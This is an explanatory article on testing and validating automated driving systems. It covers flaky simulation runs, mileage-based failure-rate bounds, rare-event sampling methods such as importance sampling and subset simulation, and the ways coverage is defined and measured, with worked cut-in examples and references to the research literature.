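The proportions differ greatly, but the same three types of collision (rear-end, sideswipe and broadside) make up 86% of the synthetic set and 89% of the real one. Song and colleagues also measured the distance between synthetic and real collisions across five features (weather, light, road surface, road condition and type of collision), and by this measure the two were similar.

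Much of the difference comes from the test setup. DeepScenario deliberately used rain and darkness in half of its scenarios, and its simulator could not represent snow or roadworks. The real-world figures depend on when and where companies chose to test, which the reports do not include. The share of crashes in rain may be low because rain is harmless or because companies seldom drove in it.

The five features also leave out speeds, gaps and the sequence of maneuvers, so they measure similarity only coarsely. A realistic rear-end collision and an absurd one could have identical values for all five. An excess of rainy crashes does no harm when the goal is to find faults, and may even help, but it is a problem if someone uses the synthetic set to decide which kinds of crash are most common and should be fixed first.

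### When the same test gives different results

A search depends on accurate scores, but the same scenario can end in a crash in one run and pass in the next. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. A third of CARLA scenarios were found to be potentially flaky, while *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5% in its own experiments, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a failure. They removed the flaky tests from their data.

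The system being tested can also make test results unreliable, even when the simulator does not. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* describes a mobile robot whose neural network response times and internal message delays varied. In the BehAVExplor experiments, some of Apollo's modules slowed down after running for a long time, which could cause crashes unrelated to the scenario, so the researchers restarted the modules regularly and replayed each failure to confirm it.

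Chance affects a search more than a fixed set of tests because the search selects extreme results. Suppose every scenario in a search is safe, but technical delays cause a crash in 5% of runs. Out of 500 runs, about 25 will end in a crash. The algorithm will rank these scenarios highest and test variants of them in the following rounds. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* warns that searching with a single simulator risks evolving flaky tests in this way.

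Replaying each of the 25 crashes once would take 25 extra runs, and only one or two would recur. But if a real fault causes a crash in only half of a scenario's runs, the tester would wrongly discard that scenario half the time. Running each suspected failure ten times and reporting the number of crashes avoids this. A cut-in that causes a crash in five runs out of ten still deserves investigation, because the same timing variations could occur in the car.

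## Estimating how often the system fails

Suppose a search algorithm finds 40 crashes in 500 simulated cut-ins. This does not mean that the system crashes in 8% of all cut-ins, because the algorithm looked for dangerous ones.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of driving that produced them, and that driving has to be typical of the traffic the system will meet. Lists of real crashes often leave out the amount of driving. NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that its database does not include miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Researchers cannot calculate such a rate for companies that keep their mileage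 private.

### Miles without a death

Let λ be the number of deaths per mile, and suppose that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. The probability of driving *m* miles without a death is then $e^{-\lambda m}$. To be 95% confident that a system's rate is below λ, a tester needs enough miles that a system with rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

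$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The same rule gave the earlier bound of 0.6% for 500 random cut-ins without a failure, since 3/500 = 0.006.

US roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to an NHTSA estimate reported by Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. A fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars, that mileage would show only that their death rate is below 1.11 per 100 million miles, a limit slightly above the US rate.

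The calculation requires zero deaths, regardless of fault, because the human rate also includes every death. Koopman warns in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that people sometimes say "no fatal crashes" when they mean "no at-fault fatal crashes". If there is one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the fleet must drive 465 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

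The national rate is a rough benchmark for a robotaxi fleet. It covers freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's safety comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas. The national rate and a fleet rate also count collisions differently. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars. If one of the cars belongs to Waymo, a fleet rate divides the death by Waymo's miles alone. This difference makes the fleet look worse, so a fair comparison would use a higher human rate and require fewer miles.

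A system with half the human death rate can also fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 294 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far more driving, because the tester must distinguish two similar rates. Riedmaier and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 billion miles for showing that an automated vehicle has fewer fatal accidents than humans by a defined factor.

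Estimating the rate of more frequent events takes fewer miles. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three events, the 95% upper limit is 7.75 divided by the mileage, or 0.029 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, about seven times as high. The mileage is therefore enough to show a large reduction in serious crashes, if the human benchmark is fair, but not enough to show whether deaths also fall.

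### When the software or the city changes

The bound assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers change their software while the miles accumulate. Suppose a new release has driven 30 million miles without a death. From those miles alone, the tester can show only that the release's death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, about ten times the national rate. Adding the miles of earlier releases gives a tighter bound, which holds only if the new release is at least as safe as they were.

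Waymo combines data from all its software releases because splitting the data would make the results less certain. It notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and it assesses each new release separately before deployment. Combining the data is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's effect so far, but it cannot rule out a fault in the latest update.

Crash rates also vary by city. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could see its crash rate rise without any change in the software. Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall. In July 2026, it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, where winters are snowy, and it also plans to operate in London, where traffic drives on the left. Miles driven in Phoenix are weak evidence of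 how often the system would fail in either city.

In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to bring "a fresh batch of challenges", because a larger fleet will routinely encounter events that were too rare to be noticed in a smaller one.

The calculation is still useful despite these objections. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepts that the assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage cannot support its claim even when every past mile counts in full, the claim is too optimistic.

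### Sampling in simulation

In simulation, testers can replace miles with runs drawn at random from a model of traffic. The share of runs that fail is then an estimate of the failure probability *P*, defined earlier as the average over that traffic. Its relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by *P*) after *N* independent runs is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}$$

In the cut-in example, where *P* was about 0.05, 1,000 runs give a relative error of 14%. For a failure probability of one in a million, the same precision takes about 53 million runs.

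Probabilities this small matter because cut-ins are common. De Gelder and Op den Camp recorded 4.7 an hour. At that rate and an average speed of 50 mph, a system that crashed in one in a million cut-ins would have about nine such crashes per 100 million miles. Most would not be fatal, but cut-ins are only one of many situations that can end in a crash.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution *q* that favors dangerous cases, instead of the traffic distribution *p*, and gives each failure a weight of *p*/*q*:

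$$\hat{P}_{fail} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_i) \notin \psi\}\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i \sim q$$

If *q* produces a certain cut-in ten times as often as real traffic does, each failure in that cut-in counts as a tenth of a failure.

Suppose the tester takes the density of gaps from the earlier cut-in example as *p*, but draws gaps evenly between 5 and 15 m:

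| Gap (m) | Density in traffic, *p* | Density in the test, *q* | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0044 | 0.1 | Collision | 0.044 |
| 12 | 0.0102 | 0.1 | Collision | 0.102 |
| 14 | 0.0131 | 0.1 | Pass | 0 |

About 83% of these runs end in a collision, but the average contribution is still 0.05, the correct failure probability. With 1,000 runs the relative error is 2.5%. Plain sampling would need about 31,000 runs to match it.

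The method works only if *q* can produce every kind of failure. Suppose the system also fails at some gaps near 40 m, where it confuses the other car with its shadow. The tester above never draws such a gap, so the estimate stays at 0.05 no matter how many runs they add. If *q* produces these gaps very rarely, the estimate usually looks stable but is too low, then jumps when one of them appears with a huge weight. Testers can reduce this risk by drawing some runs from ordinary traffic.

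The best possible *q* would contain only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. Moss and colleagues note that this is the distribution the tester is trying to find. Practical methods therefore start with a rough *q* and improve it as results come in.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the name to the reliability analysis of structures and the idea to older "splitting" methods. The tester needs a score that falls as runs become more dangerous, such as miss distance. Let *F*<sub>1</sub> be all scenarios that score below some threshold, *F*<sub>2</sub> those below a lower threshold, and so on down to *F*<sub>m</sub>, which contains only failures. Since each set lies inside the one before it, the failure probability is a product, as *Imprecise Subset Simulation*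 (2021) sets out:

$$P_{fail} = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

In the cut-in example, the shortest 10% of gaps are those below 16.7 m, which corresponds to a miss distance under 3.4 m. About half of these cut-ins end in a collision, so the failure probability is about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

For rarer failures, the tester repeats the same steps at each level:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the traffic distribution and run them.
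2. Keep the 100 with the lowest scores, and set the threshold just above them.
3. Make small changes to these 100 until there are 1,000 scenarios below the threshold, which takes 900 new runs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches actual failures.

The changes in step 3 follow a procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which keeps the scenarios in the same proportions as in traffic. Suppose the current gap is 16 m and the limit for this level is 16.7 m. A proposed change to 17.5 m is outside the level, so the procedure keeps the 16 m gap and counts it again. A proposed change to 15 m is inside the level, but traffic produces 15 m gaps only 10/11 as often as 16 m gaps, so the procedure accepts the change with 91% probability.

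A failure probability of one in a million takes six levels of 0.1 each. The first needs 1,000 runs and the other five need 900 each, or 5,500 in total. If all samples were independent, each level would contribute (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error:

$$\delta = \sqrt{6 \times 0.009} = \sqrt{0.054} \approx 23\%$$

Plain sampling needs 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054), or about 18.5 million, runs for the same error. At 13 minutes a run, the average in the CARLA experiments described earlier, subset simulation would take 50 days on one simulator and plain sampling would take about 460 years.

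The 23% relative error is a best case because it assumes that the scenarios are independent. Each scenario in a chain resembles the one before it, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) lists this dependence as a drawback of the method. If the dependence made each set of 1,000 scenarios after the first only as informative as 250 independent ones, the relative error would rise to 43%. The calculation also assumes that each threshold separates exactly 10% of the scenarios, that repeated runs give the same score, and that the chains can reach every kind of failure.

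The last assumption is the hardest to check. For example, the system might fail to detect cars with trailers, even at ordinary gaps. Similar cut-ins without a trailer have large miss distances, so the method discards them at the first level and probably never finds the fault.

Song and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues that combined subset simulation with an adaptive Markov chain method. Adaptive methods adjust how they propose changes, because very small changes produce near copies and very large ones usually leave the level. Ji and colleagues started from recorded car-following traffic and varied the vehicles' behavior to produce rare failures. Practitioners at the car manufacturer already used similar techniques, but saw the number of parameters as the main limit.

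### Bayesian safety validation

Even 5,500 runs may be too many when each is slow. A surrogate, the quick approximation described in the section on search, can reduce the number further. Suppose a tester knows that the cut-in causes a collision at every gap below some boundary and at none above it. The tester can start with the range of 5 to 60 m and halve it with each run. Ten runs locate the boundary to within about 5 cm, which determines the failure probability to within about 1.3%. Plain sampling would need more than 100,000 runs for similar precision.

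Real systems may have several boundaries of unknown shape. Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues applied to runway detection, uses a surrogate called a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. The method chooses new tests in three ways:

- Where the model is most uncertain, to find failures in unexplored areas.
- Where the predicted chance of failure is close to 50%, to locate the boundary precisely.
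- At random inside the predicted failure region, with likelier conditions drawn more often, to improve the estimate where it matters most.

The first two rules initially favor conditions that are likely in operation and gradually extend to the rest. The method then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes almost no computation to run. Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates with "orders of magnitude fewer samples" than existing methods. They were using the results to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the aircraft's machine learning components.

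The runway problem had only two parameters. A problem with more parameters needs more tests, and doubling the number of tests makes the model take about eight times as long to fit.

A surrogate can also miss failures. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the failure region learned for a simulated quadrotor drone left out some of the actual failures. The same paper tests an adaptive cruise control and uses 100 million plain samples to establish the true failure probability, 0.00845. This was possible because the two cars were modeled as simple moving points. At 13 minutes a run, 100 million runs would take one simulator almost 2,500 years, so testers of a complete driving system usually cannot confirm their estimates this way.

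### Dense reinforcement learning and reported speed-ups

In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning in *Nature*. In their simulation, the surrounding cars mostly drive like cars in recorded traffic, but a trained network occasionally makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The simulator records how much the network changes the probability, so the tester can correct for the change, as in importance sampling.

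Such a network is hard to train because almost every moment of driving is harmless and provides no useful information. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while adding simulated traffic to its surroundings.

Measured against plain sampling or ordinary driving, reported speed-ups vary widely:

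| Method | Tested on | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Following another car | Up to 100,000 times |
| Importance sampling | Lane change | Up to 20,000 times |
| Adaptive importance sampling (2018) | A complete driving system on a simulated highway | 2 to 20 times |
| Dense reinforcement learning (2023) | A real car with simulated traffic | 1,000 to 100,000 times |

*Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) cites earlier studies for the first two figures and reports a similar improvement from subset simulation. The third figure comes from *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, whose test system included deep-learning perception and control.

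The speed-up over plain sampling depends heavily on how rare the failure is, so these figures cannot be used to rank the methods. In the worked examples, importance sampling gave a speed-up of 31 times at a failure probability of 5%, and subset simulation gave one of about 3,400 times at a probability of one in a million. When a system fails often, no method can improve much on plain sampling.

Later work has focused on the traffic model. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites a simulation, published in 2025 by Feng and three co-authors, that was designed to match the statistics of naturalistic driving.

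### Traffic models, simulators and dimensions

All these estimates depend on the traffic distribution, which testers learn from recordings, and the zero-failure bound also applies to events that never appear in those recordings. If none of the 297 cut-ins that de Gelder and Op den Camp recorded was followed by emergency braking, cut-ins with emergency braking could still make up 1% of all cut-ins, since 3/297 ≈ 0.01. If the system crashed in all of those, its failure probability could be 1%, even if the simulation estimated it at one in a million. Sampling methods reduce the number of simulated runs, but not the amount of traffic that testers have to record.

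Recordings of human drivers also omit situations that automated vehicles create. For example, people might cut in more closely once they learn that robotaxis always brake for them. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* warns that accident databases and naturalistic driving data can both miss such situations.

Errors in the simulator affect the estimated failure probability. Suppose the simulated system reacts to a cut-in after 0.5 s, but the real one takes 0.6 s. The smallest safe gap is then 14.3 m instead of 13.3 m, and the true failure probability is 6.3% instead of 5.1%. The 0.1 s error makes the estimate about a fifth too low, and extra runs would not correct this because they reduce only the sampling error.

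The main limit on importance sampling is the number of parameters. When the parameters are independent, the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each parameter. If each ratio can vary by a factor of two, the weights can vary by a factor of up to 8 with three parameters and up to about 10¹⁵ with fifty. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. Subset simulation works better with many parameters because it doesn't use these weights, although its chains may still miss separate groups of failures.

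*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) found that most methods for generating scenarios adaptively could not handle complex, high-dimensional ones. It proposed adapting how testers evaluate the results instead. Practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues still raised the problem in 2026 and said that even simple cases need many parameters. A cut-in with one gap and two speeds has three parameters. A ten-second scenario in which 20 road users each choose a steering angle and an acceleration ten times a second has 4,000 parameters.

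## What coverage means and how it is measured

Testers cannot run every version of a scenario with 4,000 parameters, so they report how much they have covered. Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. If a list contains 50 road conditions and the tests include 40 of them, coverage is 80%. Deleting the ten untested conditions would raise coverage to 100% without any new tests, so the figure means little unless the reader knows what is on the list.

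*SCOUT* (2025) defines the coverage of a driving data set as the degree to which it includes all possible conditions, behaviors and hazards in the operational design domain (ODD). Nobody has a list of all possible hazards, so testers count something narrower. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) follows two requirements that Rob Alexander and colleagues set out in 2015: the measure should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Miles driven and the number of failures found do not qualify, because miles have no maximum and nobody knows how many failures there are to find.

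The three ways of finding scenarios lead testers to count different things:

| Approach | What testers count | What 100% shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Requirements, traffic rules or ODD conditions | Each item on the list has a test | Whether the list omits something |
| Data-driven | Scenario types in recordings | The data contain every listed type, or every recorded moment fits one | Whether other roads have further types |
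| Search-based | Regions or value combinations in a parameter space | Each region or combination has a test | What happens between the tested values |
| Search-based | Distinct behaviors of the ego vehicle | Usually unreachable, because the total is unknown | Which behaviors the search has not produced |

### Requirements, conditions and recordings

*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 papers and found that requirements coverage was the most common kind. Twelve of the papers used a coverage criterion without saying so. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) explain that tests can reach 100% requirements coverage without including a situation that no requirement mentions, such as overtaking an unusually wide vehicle.

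ODD coverage uses conditions instead of requirements. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp label each recorded scenario with tags, such as "rain", and count how often each tag occurs in each category of scenario, such as cut-ins:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\min(N_1, n) + \min(N_2, n) + \dots + \min(N_P, n)}{nP}$$

Here *P* is the number of ways to pair a tag with a category, each *N* is the number of recorded scenarios for one pair, and *n* is the number the tester wants of each. Suppose the tester wants ten of each and has these recordings:

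| | Rain | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 4 | 12 |
| Car ahead brakes | 30 | 15 |

Coverage is (4 + 10 + 10 + 10)/40 = 85%. The 30 braking scenarios in rain count as only ten, so they cannot make up for the missing cut-ins.

The researchers applied the formula to more than 200,000 scenarios from the German drone footage, using 10 categories and 18 tags. Each tag occurred at least ten times in each category, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. But the tags described only the types, positions and movements of vehicles, so this figure does not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

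They also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining time, there was no other vehicle nearby, or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. The gap was therefore harmless here, but in another data set a similar gap might contain a maneuver that nobody had defined.

Testers can also use recordings to find gaps in coverage. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a method that calculates which combinations of features are possible and lists those that never occurred in the test drives. A tester could then stage the missing combinations in a simulator.

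### Pairs, triples and what they miss

If a scenario has ten parameters and the tester picks five values for each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At 13 minutes a run, one simulator would need about 240 years to try them all.

Combinatorial testing covers all the combinations of only a few parameters at a time. With ten parameters of five values each, any two parameters have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values. Each test contains one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and covering every triple takes at least 5³ = 125. These numbers are small because each test covers one combination for all 45 pairs of parameters at once. The actual minimums are somewhat higher, since 25 and 125 tests are enough for at most six such parameters.

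Pairwise tests will trigger any failure that two of the chosen values cause on their own, but they can miss failures that need three or more. For example, a perception module might miss a car only if the car is white, the sun is low and the road is wet. Color, sun angle and road surface have 125 combinations, so a set of 40 pairwise tests leaves out at least 85 of them.

The cut-in shows the same problem with ordinary parameters. Let the gap take five evenly spaced values from 5 to 60 m, the ego vehicle's speed five from 20 to 36 m/s, and the other car's speed five from 10 to 30 m/s. A system that reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² crashes in many of the 125 combinations, but in only three of them does Regulation 157 require it to avoid the crash:

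| Ego vehicle (m/s) | Other car (m/s) | Gap tested (m) | Must avoid a crash above (m) | Smallest safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 15 | 18.75 | 18.6 | 20.6 |
| 32 | 15 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| 36 | 15 | 46.25 | 44.1 | 47.3 |

A set of 25 tests can include every pair of these values without including any of the three rows. A set that covers every triple would include all three rows, but it would still miss the violation at 25 m/s, 15 m/s and 12.5 m, because the grid has no ego vehicle speed of 25 m/s and no gap of 12.5 m.

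### Regions, behaviors and generated scenes

*Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) measures coverage as an area. The method places each scenario on a map according to its features, calculates a boundary around all possible scenarios, and divides the area the tests occupy by the area inside the boundary. Two test sets covered 33% and 50% of the possible area. The empty areas show a tester where to look next, but not how many failures to expect.

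Other tools measure coverage by what the ego vehicle does. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, built a fuzzer that keeps a test for further changes if the vehicle drives over a part of the road not reached in earlier tests. They hoped that more varied driving would lead to more unusual situations, and the fuzzer found several flaws that Apollo's developers later fixed. But a vehicle can repeat the same mistake in many places, and each new place would increase this kind of coverage.

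When a learned world model generates the traffic, the tester may not get the scenario they asked for. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes requested, realized and valid coverage. Suppose a tester requests 20 conditions, such as a pedestrian crossing at night in the rain. The model produces 16 of them, and 12 of those runs are plausible and not duplicates. Realized coverage is then 80% and valid coverage is 60%. In the paper's main experiment, 304 of 360 requests became complete runs and the other 56 were partial.

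### Known and unknown hazards

Covering a parameter space is only a means of finding out where a system fails. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* separates three goals that people call coverage: exploring a given scenario space, finding all the critical scenarios in it, and finding all the system's weaknesses along with the conditions that trigger them. The review considers the third goal the most important and explains why exploration alone may not achieve it. A search that scores runs by the time to a head-to-tail collision can record a side collision as harmless. Even a search that finds every critical scenario in its space will miss hard braking by the other car if every scenario in the space has that car holding its speed.

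SOTIF, the standard on hazards that arise without any equipment fault, addresses the same problem by dividing scenarios into four groups. A scenario is hazardous if it causes the system to behave hazardously, so the division depends on the system as well as the traffic. For the example system, the groups might contain:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A cut-in at 30 m | A transporter with cars facing backward, which the system happens to handle |
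| **Hazardous** | A cut-in at 12.5 m, where the system reacts too late | A car with a trailer, which the system misjudges |

The aim is to make the unknown hazardous group as small as possible. The three approaches contribute in different ways:

- Hazard analysis and other expert knowledge put suspected hazards on the known side before anyone has driven a mile.
- Recordings reveal kinds of situations that the experts did not think of.
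- Search finds hazardous values inside a situation that someone has already described, such as a particular gap and speed.

None of them makes the known hazardous group smaller. The developer has to repair the system or exclude the situation from the ODD to do that. A software update can also make a scenario hazardous again, so developers repeat old tests.

No one can count the unknown hazardous group directly. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that the standard requires sufficiently low residual risk and suggests 16 methods for evaluating it, but provides no metric for how completely a set of scenarios represents the ODD. They reviewed 159 papers and concluded that scenarios from existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements.

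### When new types stop appearing

Testers can instead track how often recordings still contain new scenario types. At first, nearly every hour of driving adds some to the collection. Later, most scenarios belong to types already collected, and the curve of distinct types against hours driven flattens.

The Good–Turing estimate, a general statistical method, approximates the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen type. It divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 recorded scenarios include 40 types that occurred only once, the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At 30 scenarios an hour, the fleet would meet a new type about every eight hours.

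The estimate applies only to the roads and seasons in which the fleet recorded, and it depends on how finely the tester defines a type. The curve flattens quickly if all cut-ins are one type, but it may never flatten if each combination of vehicle, weather and road counts separately. A low rate of new types also does not indicate how dangerous the remaining ones are, because an event that happens once in 100,000 scenarios barely affects the estimate, even if it is always fatal.

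Cui and colleagues use a similar rule to decide when to stop a simulation campaign. The campaign can stop only when, over a recent window of runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, few new kinds of failure have appeared, and the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate is small. The runs must also leave no gaps in the required conditions, and few of them can be invalid. The tester chooses all the thresholds.

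A flat coverage curve is weaker evidence in a search than in recordings because it may reflect a limit of the search algorithm, as it probably did for AV-Fuzzer. Practitioners have no established way to decide when coverage is sufficient, according to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026).

### Six terms that are easy to confuse

Birkemeyer and colleagues use "completeness" for what other researchers call coverage. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a review led by the Dutch research organization TNO, separate six terms:

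| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario's description contains everything the test needs | A cut-in file that omits the other car's speed is incomplete |
| Coverage | How much of the ODD a set of scenarios addresses | Daytime cut-ins leave night driving uncovered |
| Criticality | How much risk a scenario involves | The time to collision is 1.3 s |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios in a set differ | A hundred nearly identical cut-ins have little diversity |
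| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs in traffic | Drivers met 4.7 cut-ins an hour |
| Complexity | How challenging a scenario is for a driver or system | A cut-in among 20 road users is harder to follow than one with a single car |

In this scheme, completeness refers to the depth of a single description, and coverage refers to the breadth of a whole set of descriptions. Completeness also depends on the system under test. The color of the car ahead may matter to a system that relies on cameras, but not to one that uses only radar.

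A set of scenarios can score well on criticality and badly on diversity. Li and colleagues cite an example in which a test method called DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the ego vehicle.

Coverage also differs from exposure, which is how often the fleet meets a condition. A test set with one cut-in in sunshine and one in a sandstorm covers both conditions equally, even if the fleet meets sandstorms once a year. To estimate risk, the tester has to weight each result by exposure. Low coverage is not always a fault, because a tag list might include combinations that no test needs. The TNO review gives the example of rain inside a tunnel.

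### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

If coverage is a good guide to testing, test sets with higher coverage should find more faults. Hawkins and Alexander checked this with a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a small road network. They divided three distances into six levels each, which gave 216 situations. The distances were from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Then they put seven faults into the software one at a time, such as halving the range at which it detected road markings.

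One method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell among the 216. The other ran random maps for the same computing time.

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |

More than doubling the coverage brought only a small improvement. In a separate experiment where coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, it explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

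The faults were easy to find, since a fifth of the random maps revealed all seven. The car was also unreliable. About a third of runs had an accident without any seeded fault, so some of the apparent discoveries were coincidences. The largest difference was for two faults that appear only during overtaking, which coverage-guided maps revealed in 16 percentage points more runs. Those maps had longer routes and so probably more overtaking. This suggests that coverage helps when the counted set is related to the fault, as route length happened to be here.

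Results from search tools fit that explanation. For example, BehAVExplor found a greater variety of violations by rewarding new behavior. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a fuzzer, tested on Apollo, that measures how varied the links are between scenes and the vehicle's actions, and how varied the causes of its violations are. The fuzzer increased the variety of actions by 22% and the variety of violations by 134%. Such results support counting behavior, but they compare whole tools and do not show how many extra faults a given increase in coverage would find. For neural networks, most studies found little relation between neuron coverage and faults.

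### Sifakis's objection and two replies

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007 and helped to develop CCTest, considers the lack of a coverage theory a basic flaw in current safety claims. In an October interview by Xiao (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), he said a US company's claimed figure of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident is meaningless unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle setup. More fundamentally, he argued, engineers need criteria that show their tests have covered all possible dangerous situations. Such criteria exist for conventional software but not for automated vehicles, so he sees no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe. Sifakis advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis and follows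 a step-by-step approach he supports.

His work with Li and colleagues explains why the criteria are hard to transfer. Coverage saves effort only if one test can represent many, and they identify two properties that make this possible. "Rationality" means that a system passing a hard test also passes easier ones. Several systems in the CCTest experiments lacked this property. "Determinacy" means that a system completing a maneuver safely would also do so if started from any point along the way.

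Constant braking at 6 m/s² is determinate. A car that brakes from 30 m/s needs 75 m to stop. After 12 m it has slowed to 27.5 m/s and needs 63 m more, the same distance as if it had started at 27.5 m/s. A test from 30 m/s therefore also covers 27.5 m/s. Seven of the eight systems that Li and colleagues tested did not behave this way. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it reached that speed while braking from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m. Li and colleagues warn that without determinacy, even a simple braking requirement may need an infinite number of tests.

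They recommend designing driving systems to have both properties. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes breaking complex scenarios into simple ones, on the grounds that a system's decisions depend on local traffic rules and its immediate surroundings. In the interview, Sifakis estimated that driving consists of about 15 maneuvers. He said that engineers can verify these one by one, but that verifying their combinations is harder.

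Requiring proof that the tests cover every danger is stricter than conventional software testing, in which a program with 100% code coverage can still contain faults. Hawkins and Alexander want situation coverage to have rigor comparable to that of the structural coverage required for aviation software. They distinguish both from the absolute completeness that formal methods seek.

One reply to Sifakis is statistical. The zero-failure bound does not require a list of dangerous situations, because a random sample of real traffic includes unlisted ones too. But the bound applies only to the average failure rate and does not show that any particular situation is safe.

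This reply is much stronger for real miles than for simulated ones. Ten billion simulated miles without an accident would put the accident rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, but only in the simulated traffic. Suppose the simulator omits a situation that the fleet meets once every million miles, and the system crashes every time. That situation alone would cause 100 crashes per 100 million real miles but none in simulation, so Sifakis's criticism holds on this point.

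The other reply is that developers need not base the whole argument on coverage. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the European SUNRISE project's framework, as the TNO review describes it, coverage supports the claim that tests addressed the relevant parts of the ODD. Exposure can be used to weight the risks, and an audit examines how the manufacturer identifies and reduces hazards.

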